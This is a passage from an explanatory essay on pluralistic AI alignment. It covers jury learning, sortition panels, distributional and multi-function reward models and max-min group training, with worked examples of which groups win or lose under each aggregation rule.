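while keeping twelve seats in total and requiring an average rating above 1. Suppose a jury has three women and nine men, and the model predicts an average rating of 1.5 for women and 0.7 for men. The jury's average is 0.9, so the comment is not toxic. With four women it would be 0.97 and with five 1.03, so reversing the verdict takes two seats. If there are more groups, squaring the changes makes the search prefer taking one seat from each of two groups to taking two seats from one.

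### Better predictions and unwelcome verdicts

Gordon and colleagues compared their model with a standard classifier that makes one prediction per comment for everybody. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, in points on the five-point scale.

| Annotators | One prediction for everybody | A prediction for each annotator |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
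| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The error fell for every group, and most for Black annotators. The method also predicted a whole panel's average rating better, with an error of 0.27 on 550 comments that ten people had rated, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the language model that processed the comments was very small by current standards. Later tests were less favourable. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* compared jury learning with other methods on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on toxicity, the task Gordon and colleagues had designed it for. The retest used a different model to process the text, and only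 40% of annotators overlapped between the training and test data for toxicity, compared with at least 85% for the other datasets.

Most of the original improvement came from identifying individual annotators. When Gordon and colleagues removed annotators' identities and left only their group memberships, the error was 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the gain. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) added parts specific to each demographic group to a model that already predicted individual annotators, and found no significant improvement on toxic content. Reserving a jury seat for a group therefore does little to guarantee that any particular opinion is represented. Drawing real annotators at random at least avoids treating everyone in a group as identical.

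Even if the model's error falls for every group, some groups may still get verdicts they dislike. The model can correctly predict that one person will rate a comment 0 and another will rate it 3, but a platform has to either remove the comment or keep it.

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, to see what juries they would choose, and analysed the juries of 16. Each moderator read sample comments and then filled twelve seats for an imaginary social network. In the original data, 74% of annotators were White, equivalent to about nine seats in twelve. The non-White share of the moderators' juries was 2.9 times as high as in the data, which left White jurors about three seats. The non-binary share was 31.5 times as high. Men and women both had fewer seats than their share of the data, although Gordon and colleagues describe women as common targets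 of online harassment.

On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed about these comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest. For pairs to disagree that often, the smaller side must contain about 37% of annotators on average, so more than a third would probably have opposed the verdict whichever way it went. Gordon and colleagues did not measure how satisfied any group was with the old or new verdicts, so their study can't show whether more people gained than lost.

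### Juries that choose a chatbot's answer

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The language model writes several different answers to a prompt. A jury of reward models, each standing in for one annotator, ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. The jury chooses between finished answers instead of training the language model, so a group's seats are of little use if the model never writes the kind of answer the group wants.

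Training a full reward model for every annotator would be expensive, so Freedman builds each annotator's score from a few shared parts:

annotator's score = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

Each v is a score, such as how strongly an answer respects tradition, that the developer learns once from a large dataset. The numbers c₁ to cₖ measure how much a particular annotator cares about each score. To add a juror, the developer only has to fit these few numbers to a small set of comparisons, so new jurors can be recruited as public opinion changes without learning the scores again.

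Freedman tested this on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who placed different weight on six moral concerns, including equality, loyalty and authority. After 20 comparisons per person, the fitted scores put pairs of answers in the right order 86 to 91% of the time. Juries of 30 then voted on ten answers to each of three questions. Some juries came from a single century and others had ten members from each. Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and counted the votes under four rules:

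- Plurality picks the answer with the most first places.
- Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places.
- Borda count gives points for each place in a juror's ranking.
- Copeland's method picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests.

All four voting rules usually elected the same answer in seven of the nine cases with single-century juries, but in only one of the three cases with mixed juries. One question was whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. Under plurality and instant-runoff voting, the mixed juries most often chose the 16th century's favourite answer, which rejected equal rights on religious grounds. Under Borda count and Copeland's method, they most often chose the 20th century's favourite, which would extend the vote to women in orderly steps. Full and unconditional equality, the favourite of the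 21st-century juries, was not the usual winner under any rule. Dividing the seats equally therefore did not determine which groups would lose, because the result also depended on the voting rule.

The experiment illustrates the method but is not evidence about real disagreements. Freedman set the values of each century by hand and notes that the choices of single-century juries largely follow from those settings. Under all four rules, the simulated 20th-century jury most often chose an answer that gave the state a duty to punish witches.

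Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury's values can drift from the public's. The proof assumes that developers recruit new jurors in every period and keep those from the last ω periods, and that the population's values move by at most δ per period. The distance between the jury's values and the population's is then at most

estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

The first term comes from imperfect models of the jurors, the second from having a limited number of them, and the third from outdated opinions. Keeping jurors for five periods instead of one adds at most 2δ to the third term and makes the jury five times as large. A long window could hurt groups whose views have changed recently, because the jury would still include people who hold the older views.

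### Panels drawn by lot

Jury selection can also determine whose comparisons go into training. Sana and colleagues based their method, DemPO, on citizens' assemblies, whose organisers draw members by lot from a pool of volunteers and set quotas so that the assembly resembles the population. Their quotas matched US adults on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They tried two ways of training on PRISM. One uses only the comparisons of a single panel drawn by lot, while the other uses everyone's comparisons but weights each annotator by their chance of being on such a panel.

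Let Lᵢ be the average loss on annotator i's comparisons, πᵢ their chance of selection, and k the size of the panel. Sana and colleagues show that the two methods are linked by

average over panels of [(1/k) × sum of Lᵢ over the panel] = (1/k) × sum of πᵢLᵢ over everyone

A random panel includes annotator i with probability πᵢ, so Lᵢ appears in the average that often. These probabilities add up to k because every panel has k members. Weighting each annotator by their probability of selection is therefore the same, on average, as training on a random panel.

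In the earlier example, suppose 80 majority annotators and 20 minority annotators make one comparison each, and a panel of 40 must include 20 from each group. Every minority annotator is chosen, while each majority annotator has a one in four chance. Weighting judgments by these chances counts each minority judgment four times as much as each majority judgment, while training on one panel discards 60 majority judgments. As before, the effective sample size is 64 with weighting and 40 with a panel.

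Weighting did worse than the panel when Sana and colleagues used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The panel supplied 5,737 comparisons from 145 annotators, and the full dataset had 57,750 from 1,394. The panel's model beat a model trained on the full dataset without weights 61.8% of the time, while the weighted model beat that unweighted model 52.0% of the time.

Since both methods have the same target on average, better representation can't easily explain the difference. The panel may have been a lucky draw, or repetition may have helped. Sana and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so they used each of the panel's comparisons about 20 times but each comparison in the full dataset only twice. The panel's model still came first when they shortened its training to match how far the other models' parameters had moved, but this shorter training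 still used each comparison more than 12 times. They did not test a panel of 145 people drawn without quotas, which would help to separate the effect of representation from that of a small dataset.

The weighted model's narrow win is also hard to interpret, because its training removed the extra influence that people who made many comparisons had on the unweighted model. This may account for some of the two-point advantage over an even split.

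These win rates also don't show what any group gained or lost. GPT-5.2 judged the answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write and vote on in an earlier project. If a group disliked some of those principles, a model that followed them more closely would win more often while giving that group worse answers. Sana and colleagues report no results by group. And although the panel's traits matched those of the United States, only 56 of its 145 members took part from there.

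### Who allocates the seats

If groups disagree, whoever allocates the seats can often decide the outcome. In the two-group example, average support for A is 57% with five minority seats and 43% with seven. A developer who wants B could get it by moving two seats, and the search for a counterfactual jury would find that change. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately exclude a relevant group, or fill a jury with racists and get a racist model.

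Gordon and colleagues reply that ordinary datasets also allocate seats, but the allocation goes unstated. White people have about nine seats in twelve on the toxicity data because of who rated the comments, and nobody chose that share. Gordon and colleagues argue that an explicit choice is better because people can dispute it. They want organisations to publish their juries and let the public test alternatives. They compare the resulting debates to a procedure in American courts that lets a party object when a juror is removed on improper grounds.

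Leaving the seats as they are isn't neutral, but that doesn't give a moderator or a company the right to fill them. An accidental jury may be badly skewed, but nobody designed it to produce a particular verdict. Publishing the seat assignments makes such manipulation easier to spot, but it helps an outvoted group only if someone has the power to change them. Freedman warns that without public input, a jury's democratic appearance could hide unrepresentative results.

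Even well-meant allocations can depend on something as arbitrary as the number of racial categories on a form. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted. The form offered seven racial categories, and the average jury included 5.7 of them. Spreading twelve seats across that many categories gives small groups far more than their population share. With fewer categories, White jurors would probably have had more seats.

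Population quotas leave developers less freedom over the number of seats. A lottery can still leave some people with almost no chance of selection if their combination of traits makes the quotas hard to meet. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021) used data from ten real assemblies to test LEXIMIN, an algorithm that makes the smallest chance as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Under LEXIMIN, the volunteer least likely to be selected had between 26% and 65% of the chance they would have had without quotas. In nearly every assembly, an older method gave some volunteers almost no chance.

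*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) notes that volunteers can guarantee themselves a place under LEXIMIN by misreporting their traits. In weighted training, an annotator who falsely claimed a scarce combination of traits would similarly gain influence over the model.

Someone also has to choose which traits get quotas. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, used the selection algorithm LEXIMIN to draw panels of 40 from a pool of 1,151 people in the United Kingdom, then checked how well the panels matched the pool on concern about climate change. Purely random panels would have needed to replace about 3.8 members on average to match the pool. Quotas on seven demographic traits did not reduce that number, and adding a quota for political party lowered it only to 3.6. A quota for climate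 concern itself lowered it to 1.4.

When Kalayci and colleagues asked people which of two strangers would represent them better, shared politics and shared concern about the climate mattered more than any demographic trait. A group defined by its opinions can therefore be underrepresented on a panel that meets every demographic quota. Adding quotas for opinions would help, but each new quota makes a suitable panel harder to find. When Sana and colleagues used seven traits, the largest panel they could form from 1,394 annotators had 145 members.

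## Reward models that keep the disagreement

Jury learning requires knowing who made each judgment, which few preference datasets record. A distributional reward model is designed to preserve disagreement without that information, by giving each answer a spread of scores instead of one number. An answer that everybody finds fairly good then looks different from one that most people love and some hate, even if their average scores are the same.

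### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. It includes who the annotator is, which instructions they followed and any lapses of judgment. In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions, and 80% of its users have high incomes. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score that information low. This benefits high-income students slightly, but low-income students may never hear about money they need. Because the data doesn't include income, a single score can't show that the two groups disagree.

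Their method comes in two forms. The mean-and-variance form gives each answer a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of scores with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the chosen answer, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula gives A a 92% chance. If both are 2, it gives 64%. A Bradley-Terry model can represent that 64% only by shrinking the gap between the scores. A distributional model can tell a small gap from a wide spread by looking at other comparisons: a divisive answer will lose fairly often even to answers with a much lower mean.

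The categorical form gives each answer a probability for every point on a fixed scale of evenly spaced scores. The chance that answer A is preferred to answer B is the total probability of all score combinations in which A scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Unlike a normal distribution, this form can have two peaks, one for people who like the answer and one for people who dislike it.

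To measure hidden context in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of mean scores across answers / (that variance + average variance within answers)

An r² near 1 means that the answers themselves explain nearly all the variation in scores. The test used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The mean-and-variance form gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined, although the model's input didn't include which instruction applied. The categorical form gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both forms detected the conflict, but their values for the same data differ so much that a single r² means little by itself.

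### Tests on real disagreement

Two sets of instructions create a sharper conflict than most differences between people. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested distributional models on two datasets where several people judged each pair of answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The table shows how often each model chose the answer that annotators preferred, and how well it detected strongly divisive pairs. The detection score is the chance that the model ranks a random strongly divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair that isn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

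| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on every judgment | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Original mean-and-variance | 53.3% | 57.4% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Revised mean-and-variance | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Categorical, trained on ratings | – | 65.9% | – | 0.65 |

The Bradley-Terry model's score gaps did not usefully predict disagreement. The original distributional method predicted it weakly, but on MultiPref it was barely better than chance at choosing the preferred answer. Zhang and colleagues fixed most of the accuracy problem by using more of the data, including ties and whether a preference was slight or strong. Their version also takes into account that a person who likes one answer will probably like a similar one, whereas the original treats the two scores as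 independent.

These were small models, and later work has mostly tried to make the spread more flexible. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a categorical model whose spread of scores can have several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) also drops the fixed scale. Its model turns random noise into a score in small steps, much as image generators turn noise into pictures. Running it 32 times on the same answer produces 32 scores that form the spread.

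Wang and colleagues compared these spreads with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, where about a quarter of responses had received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The model produced separate peaks for 63% of those responses, but also for 38% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. If these rates hold across the whole dataset, nearly half of the model's predictions with separate peaks were for responses that raters roughly agreed on. Some of those responses may still be contested, since three to five raters can agree by chance.

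A wide spread can also reflect the model's uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues excluded the 30% of mathematics problems where the spreads left the choice of answer least certain, accuracy rose from 51% to 57%. Whether a solution is correct isn't a matter of taste, so the spreads on mathematics problems must partly measure how hard it was for the model to recognise a correct one. A developer who reads every wide spread as a conflict between groups will mistake some of the model's uncertainty for disagreement.

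Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out another weakness. Adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same number, leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so choices alone can't determine the constant or the scale. They prove that two extra labels per answer, which record whether its quality is above a low and a high threshold, are enough to determine both. Without the labels, a mean-and-variance model trained on HelpSteer3 ranked 78.7% of benchmark pairs correctly, about the same as Bradley-Terry's 79.4%. With them, accuracy was between 79.9% and 83.8%. However, shifting or rescaling all the scores doesn't change how answers rank, and the labels came from other AI models. The improvement may therefore come more from the information those models supplied than from fixing the constant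 and the scale.

### Several reward functions instead of one

A developer can also represent disagreement with several complete reward functions, each of which ranks every answer in its own way. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), give each function a weight and require the weights to match people's choices. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B, the functions that rank A above B should have 80% of the weight. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer A, and q the total weight of the functions that do. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

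average of (q − p)² ≤ ε

over random prompts and pairs of answers. The developer needs to know how annotators split on each pair, but not who they were or what groups they belonged to.

The main theorem shows that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. A simple version of the argument draws n annotators at random and gives their reward functions equal weight. The expected squared error on a pair is then p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n). At least one possible draw must do as well as the average, so 25 functions are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points. This proves that a good set exists, but developers can't use the argument to find one because they can't see annotators' reward functions. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt.

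Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set one function at a time. They train the first on the annotators' vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors, adjusting the weights as they go. They tested this with a small open model on four datasets. Their benchmark was the best possible single ranking, which always sides with the majority. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B, that ranking puts all the weight on A and has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. Two to four functions were enough to beat the benchmark on new prompts in every dataset, and the gains levelled off at about six.

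The benchmark is weaker than an ordinary reward model in one respect, because a Bradley-Terry model can also give A an 80% chance instead of siding wholly with the majority. The advantage of several functions appears after policy training. A policy trained on one model with a weak KL penalty chooses A almost every time, while separate policies can preserve the split.

A calibrated set might include reward functions that represent extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can delete the functions that disagree with people unusually often and still keep the set roughly calibrated. But if a population splits 80/20 on every pair, the minority's function disagrees with a random annotator 80% of the time, and the majority's does so 20% of the time. A rule that deletes any function with more than three times the lowest achievable disagreement, here 20%, would remove the minority's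 views altogether.

### The same scores, different losers

Suppose a reward model has correctly recorded every user's scores for two answers, A and B. A gets a 1 from 80% of users and a 0 from the other 20%, while B gets a 0.7 from everyone. The developer still has to decide which answer people get.

| Rule | How often users get A | Average score, the 80% | Average score, the 20% | Average score, everyone |
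|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Highest minimum | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sample a reward function by weight | 80% | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

Choosing by the mean leaves the minority with nothing. Choosing by the lowest score makes each minority member 0.7 better off and each majority member 0.3 worse off. (Max-min training applies a similar idea to the averages of whole groups.) Even if only one user in a hundred scored A at 0, the lowest-score rule would still choose B, and 99 people would each lose 0.3 so that one could gain 0.7. A single mistaken rating would have the same effect.

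Many rules lie between these two. One subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. A's standard deviation is 0.4, so A's score falls below B's once the multiple exceeds 0.25. Wang and colleagues used a multiple of 0.4, which would choose B. The shape of the distribution also matters, because a normal distribution with A's true mean and standard deviation implies that 60% of people prefer A to B, when 80% do.

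In Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiments, the rule for ranking answers made more difference than keeping the disagreement in the model. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, and the categorical model did so 32% of the time when answers were ranked by their mean score. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of the same model's distribution cut this to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness.

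Penalising disagreement can also raise average satisfaction. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, generated several answers to each prompt and chose among them with a rule that penalises disagreement. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, choosing the answer with the highest estimated mean gave an average human rating of 7.62, while their best version of the rule gave 8.34. It also cut the standard deviation between raters from 1.00 to 0.65. Choosing the highest mean would give the best average if the estimates were right, so some of them must have been wrong. The penalty probably helped by avoiding answers whose means were overestimated. *DARC* gives no results by group, so a group that preferred the more divisive answers could have lost.

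Sampling among reward functions in a simple proportional lottery spreads the loss across prompts. On prompts like the one in the table, majority members get the answer they like less one time in five, and minority members four times in five. After ten such prompts, a minority member has an 11% chance of never having received B. Someone who asks only once gets either the answer they prefer or the one they like less. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling mainly for creative work, and think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested subjects.

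### When the same people lose every time

Suppose there are two such prompts, and 20% of people dislike the popular answer to each. Choosing the popular answer both times makes 20% of users lose twice if the two groups are the same people, or 40% lose once if the groups have no overlap. Each answer has the same spread of scores in both cases, so a distributional reward model can't tell whether the same people keep losing.

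Complete reward functions can represent either case, but pairwise calibration doesn't show which is true. If two comparisons each split 80% to 20%, a set of two opposed functions weighted 80% and 20% matches the votes. A set of three functions also matches them if one favours both popular answers and has a weight of 60%, and the other two each reject a different one of those answers and have weights of 20%. Pairwise votes can also hide which answers people like best. If people split evenly on every pair of three answers, half may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, or all six orders may be equally common. In the second case, B is the favourite of a third of people, but a calibrated set containing only the orders A, B, C and C, B, A would never rank it first.

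The missing information is which choices came from the same annotator. In their survey of social choice and alignment, Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison from each annotator is not enough to identify the types of people in a population and how common each type is, but two are enough under mild conditions.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, try to recover the groups' reward functions without knowing who chose what. They treat every comparison as a separate goal and look for candidates that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other candidate gets all the same comparisons right and at least one more. They prove that if nobody makes mistakes, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal in this sense. The search, called lexicase selection, works as follows:

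1. Shuffle the comparisons.
2. Discard every candidate that gets the first comparison wrong, unless they all do.
3. Repeat with the next comparison until one candidate is left or the comparisons run out.
4. Keep the survivor, reshuffle, and select again until there is a full set.
5. Change the survivors slightly at random and start over.

Each shuffle puts different comparisons first, so a candidate that suits a minority can survive even if most comparisons count against it. If one candidate fits the majority and another fits the minority, the first comparison on which they differ decides between them. When the minority supplies 20% of those comparisons, its candidate is selected about 20% of the time, so a group's representation in the set still depends on its share of the data.

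The method worked well on simulated groups. In a small grid world where one group preferred the upper door and the other the lower, it found a policy for each group, while a baseline that trained many policies in a more standard way found a policy for only one. On the jailbreak test, it ranked the harmful answer higher 17.6% of the time without added caution. Ranking answers by the 10th percentile of scores across the set lowered that to 15.0%, slightly worse than the cautious categorical model's 13.4%. This is unsurprising because each jailbreak prompt involves only one choice, so it doesn't matter whether the same people lose again later.

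The repair is incomplete when two disputes are unrelated. The comparisons don't record who made them, so random shuffles can produce every combination of views, including ones nobody holds. The method can link two disputes only if something in the answers connects them, such as a preference for caution that shows up in both.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest using a few of a person's own comparisons to pick the reward function that suits them. If everyone has to share one model, the developer again needs a rule for combining the reward functions. Under the 10th-percentile rule, a group can block an answer that everyone else likes if its views make up 11% of the set, but not if they make up 9%.

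## Training for the worst-served group

A developer with a separate reward model for each group can train the shared policy for whichever group it currently serves worst. Each group then gets the same protection, whether it makes up 2% of users or 40%.

### The max-min objective

Let rᵤ be the reward model for group u. Max-min training looks for the policy that maximises

(lowest average rᵤ of any group) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

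Chakraborty and colleagues base training for the worst-served group on the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. They apply the rule to group averages, so it doesn't protect a badly served person in a well-served group.

In the two-group example, the majority prefers A nine times in ten, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2 in its own reward model. The minority has the same gap in favour of B. Suppose each group's less-liked answer scores 0 and there is no KL penalty. If the policy writes A with probability a, the majority's average reward is 2.2a and the minority's is 2.2(1 − a). The lower of these is highest when a is 50%. With fixed weights, the policy would flip from all A to all B at a tipping point. Max-min training settles at that point, and the policy writes each answer half the time.

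Majority and minority members then both prefer the policy's answer to the other one 50% of the time, compared with 90% for the majority and 10% for the minority under the original weights. With an 80% majority, the average over everyone falls from 74% to 50%. If the minority were 1% of the population, max-min training would produce the same policy, and the average would fall from 89% to 50%.

### A reward model for each group

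Chakraborty and colleagues' argument against using a single reward model rests on a theorem about the trained policy. They compare two policies by the group's own reward model, after subtracting the KL penalty: the best possible policy for that group, and the policy trained on everyone's pooled comparisons. The difference is the group's alignment gap, and they prove that

alignment gap ≥ c × ε × (1 − w)

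Here w is the group's weight, and c depends on the models and grows as the KL penalty weakens. The number ε measures how distinct the group is. With two groups and one pair of answers, it is the difference between the shares of each group that prefer answer A. With more groups, it is how much further the group is from some comparison group than any other group is.

In the example, ε is 0.8, so the bound is 0.64c for the minority and 0.16c for the majority. With equal weights it is 0.4c for each. The two bounds always add up to 0.8c, so reweighting can move this guaranteed loss from one group to the other but can't remove it. The theorem doesn't show how large the loss is in practice. A max-min policy doesn't resolve the conflict either, because any policy that two opposed groups share must fall short of the best policy for at least one of them.

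Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, works as follows:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that person's choices taken together.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of its own annotators, and repeat from step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, adjust the policy to raise that group's reward, and repeat.

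The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not anyone's age or country. In tests with simulated users, the method had sorted every user into the correct group after four rounds. Real groups are probably less uniform and harder to separate.

In a small first test, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced long positive reviews, while max-min training produced short positive ones. The majority had little to lose from max-min training because it didn't care about length.

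In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated three pairs of groups with different tastes and judged answers to 50 prompts. The table shows how often it chose each trained model's answers over the starting model's.

| Pair | Group | One reward model, 10:1 data | One reward model, equal data | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Majority | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| First | Minority | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
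| Second | Majority | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| Second | Minority | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | Majority | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Third | Minority | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

Max-min training raised the minority's win rate by an average of 12 points and the majority's by nearly 2, compared with training on 10:1 data. But if GPT-4 judged each prompt once, every win rate has a standard error of about seven points. The minority's gain is probably real, because it appears in all three pairs. The majority showed no clear loss, but a test this small could easily miss a loss of several points.

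The comparison also favours max-min training because its reward models appear to be trained on equal numbers of users from each group, while the baseline used a 10:1 split. Against a single reward model trained on equal data, the minority's average gain shrinks to about four points, so nearly two-thirds of the improvement over the baseline came with the more balanced data.

### Raising weights during training

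In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply the same principle to Direct Preference Optimization, which has no separate reward model. (The method shares the initials GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, but the two are unrelated.) They minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. After each comparison from group g, the algorithm updates the group's weight by

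new weight = old weight × exp(η × (N/N_g) × loss)

and rescales all the weights to sum to one. N is the total number of comparisons, N_g is the number from group g, and η sets how fast the weights move. The factor N/N_g makes up for the fact that small groups come up less often. Suppose two equally large groups start with equal weights, η is 0.1, and their losses stay at 1.0 and 0.5. After ten comparisons from each, the first group has 73% of the weight.

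In simulations, fixed weights that corrected for group size did nearly as well as adaptive weights when the groups differed only in size. Adaptive weights helped more when one group's preferences were also harder to learn.

Ramesh and colleagues then trained a small open model, Gemma-2B, to predict the most popular answers to survey questions in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Adaptive weights improved the results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between the best and the worst. The second and fifth groups gained weight and the other three lost it. If the groups follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, the method gave more weight to Egypt and Japan and less to India and China, even though Japan had the most data (712 examples) and India and China had the least (376 and 309). A group can be badly served because its answers are hard to predict, even if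 it has plenty of data.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that training for the worst case may lower average performance, but they give no figure in their discussion for what the other three countries lost. Their experiment probably understates the conflict between countries. The countries competed for influence over the model during training, but every prompt named the country, so the model could give each one a different answer.

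High loss also doesn't always mean that a group is badly served. If a group splits evenly between two answers, even the best model can't get its average log loss below 0.69. If nine in ten members agree, the loss can fall to 0.33. With ordinary comparison data, the algorithm could keep giving weight to a divided group that it can't serve any better, at the expense of groups that it could serve better.

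### Minorities too small to model

The goal of max-min training doesn't depend on group size, but the accuracy of each group's reward model still depends on how much data the group supplies. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. The minority's results got worse as its share of the data fell, and it needed a share of about 20% to nearly match the majority. A standard bound on the error of a group's reward model shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so cutting a minority's share from 20% to 5% roughly doubles the bound.

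Their remedy is to learn from everyone what the groups have in common. Each group's score becomes a weighted mixture of a few shared features:

rᵤ = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

The features f₁ to fₖ are learned from the whole dataset, and only the mixture is specific to the group. Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound for this method that depends on the size of the whole dataset. Taken literally, the bound would hold even for a group with no comparisons, which is impossible because a group's mixture has to come from its own judgments. Sharing features reduces the amount of data a small group needs, but the group still needs some of its own.

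One test again used film reviews, but this time the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. The table gives each group's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the trained policy's reviews.

| Minority share of data | Majority, separate reward models | Majority, shared features | Minority, separate reward models | Minority, shared features |
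|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.687 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.628 | 0.690 |
| 10% | 0.592 | 0.767 | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| 20% | 0.523 | 0.750 | 0.673 | 0.725 |

Both groups did better with shared features than with separate reward models, whatever the groups' relative sizes. With separate models, the majority was always the worse-off group, although max-min training is supposed to raise the lowest score. When the researchers trained on the true scores instead, the majority reached 0.848 and the minority 0.808. Inaccurate reward models can therefore greatly lower the majority's score without raising the minority's.

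The groups disagreed more sharply in a second test, on mathematics problems. Both put 20% of their weight on a correct answer. The majority put the other 80% on brevity, and the minority put it on long, step-by-step explanations. With separate reward models, raising the minority's share of the data from 5% to 20% lifted its score from 0.137 to 0.296 and lowered the majority's from 0.687 to 0.522. The majority lost about as much as the minority gained, which is the clearest sign in these experiments of what a majority gives up when max-min training starts to work. Both scores did not fit this trend when the minority's share was 1%.

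Shared features helped the mathematics minority only when it was scarce, raising its score from 0.137 to 0.288 at a 5% share. At 15% and 20%, separate reward models served it slightly better, probably because it then had enough data to show how its tastes differed. Training on the true scores gave the minority 0.415 and the majority 0.784, so better reward models could have left both groups better off than any version the researchers trained on estimated scores.

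### Minimum, average and adaptive rules

MaxMin-RLHF adjusts the policy for one group at a time. A gentler approach counts every group at each step but gives more weight to those the policy has served badly so far. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) tested this in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. In federated training, groups keep their data private. The developer sends them the policy's answers, each group returns its scores, and the developer combines these into one reward.

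Researchers compared training on the lowest score, the highest score, the average and an adaptive rule, using a survey of opinions around the world. The results were often close. Taking the lowest score did worst when they trained the policy to rank survey answers as each country would and scored the rankings by a version of the Borda count. The average country scored 0.53 with the lowest score, 0.58 with averaging and 0.61 with the adaptive rule. The worst-served country scored 0.44, 0.47 and 0.45, respectively.

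One reason may be that this rule takes the lowest score for each answer separately, while MaxMin-RLHF compares groups' averages over many answers. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to one group and 0 to another, B is worth the reverse, and C is worth 0.4 to both. This rule selects C every time, but choosing A and B equally often would give both groups an average of 0.5.

The same researchers refined the adaptive rule in *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026). It keeps a running average hᵤ of each group's past scores and sets the group's weight in proportion to

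exp((1 − hᵤ)/0.1)

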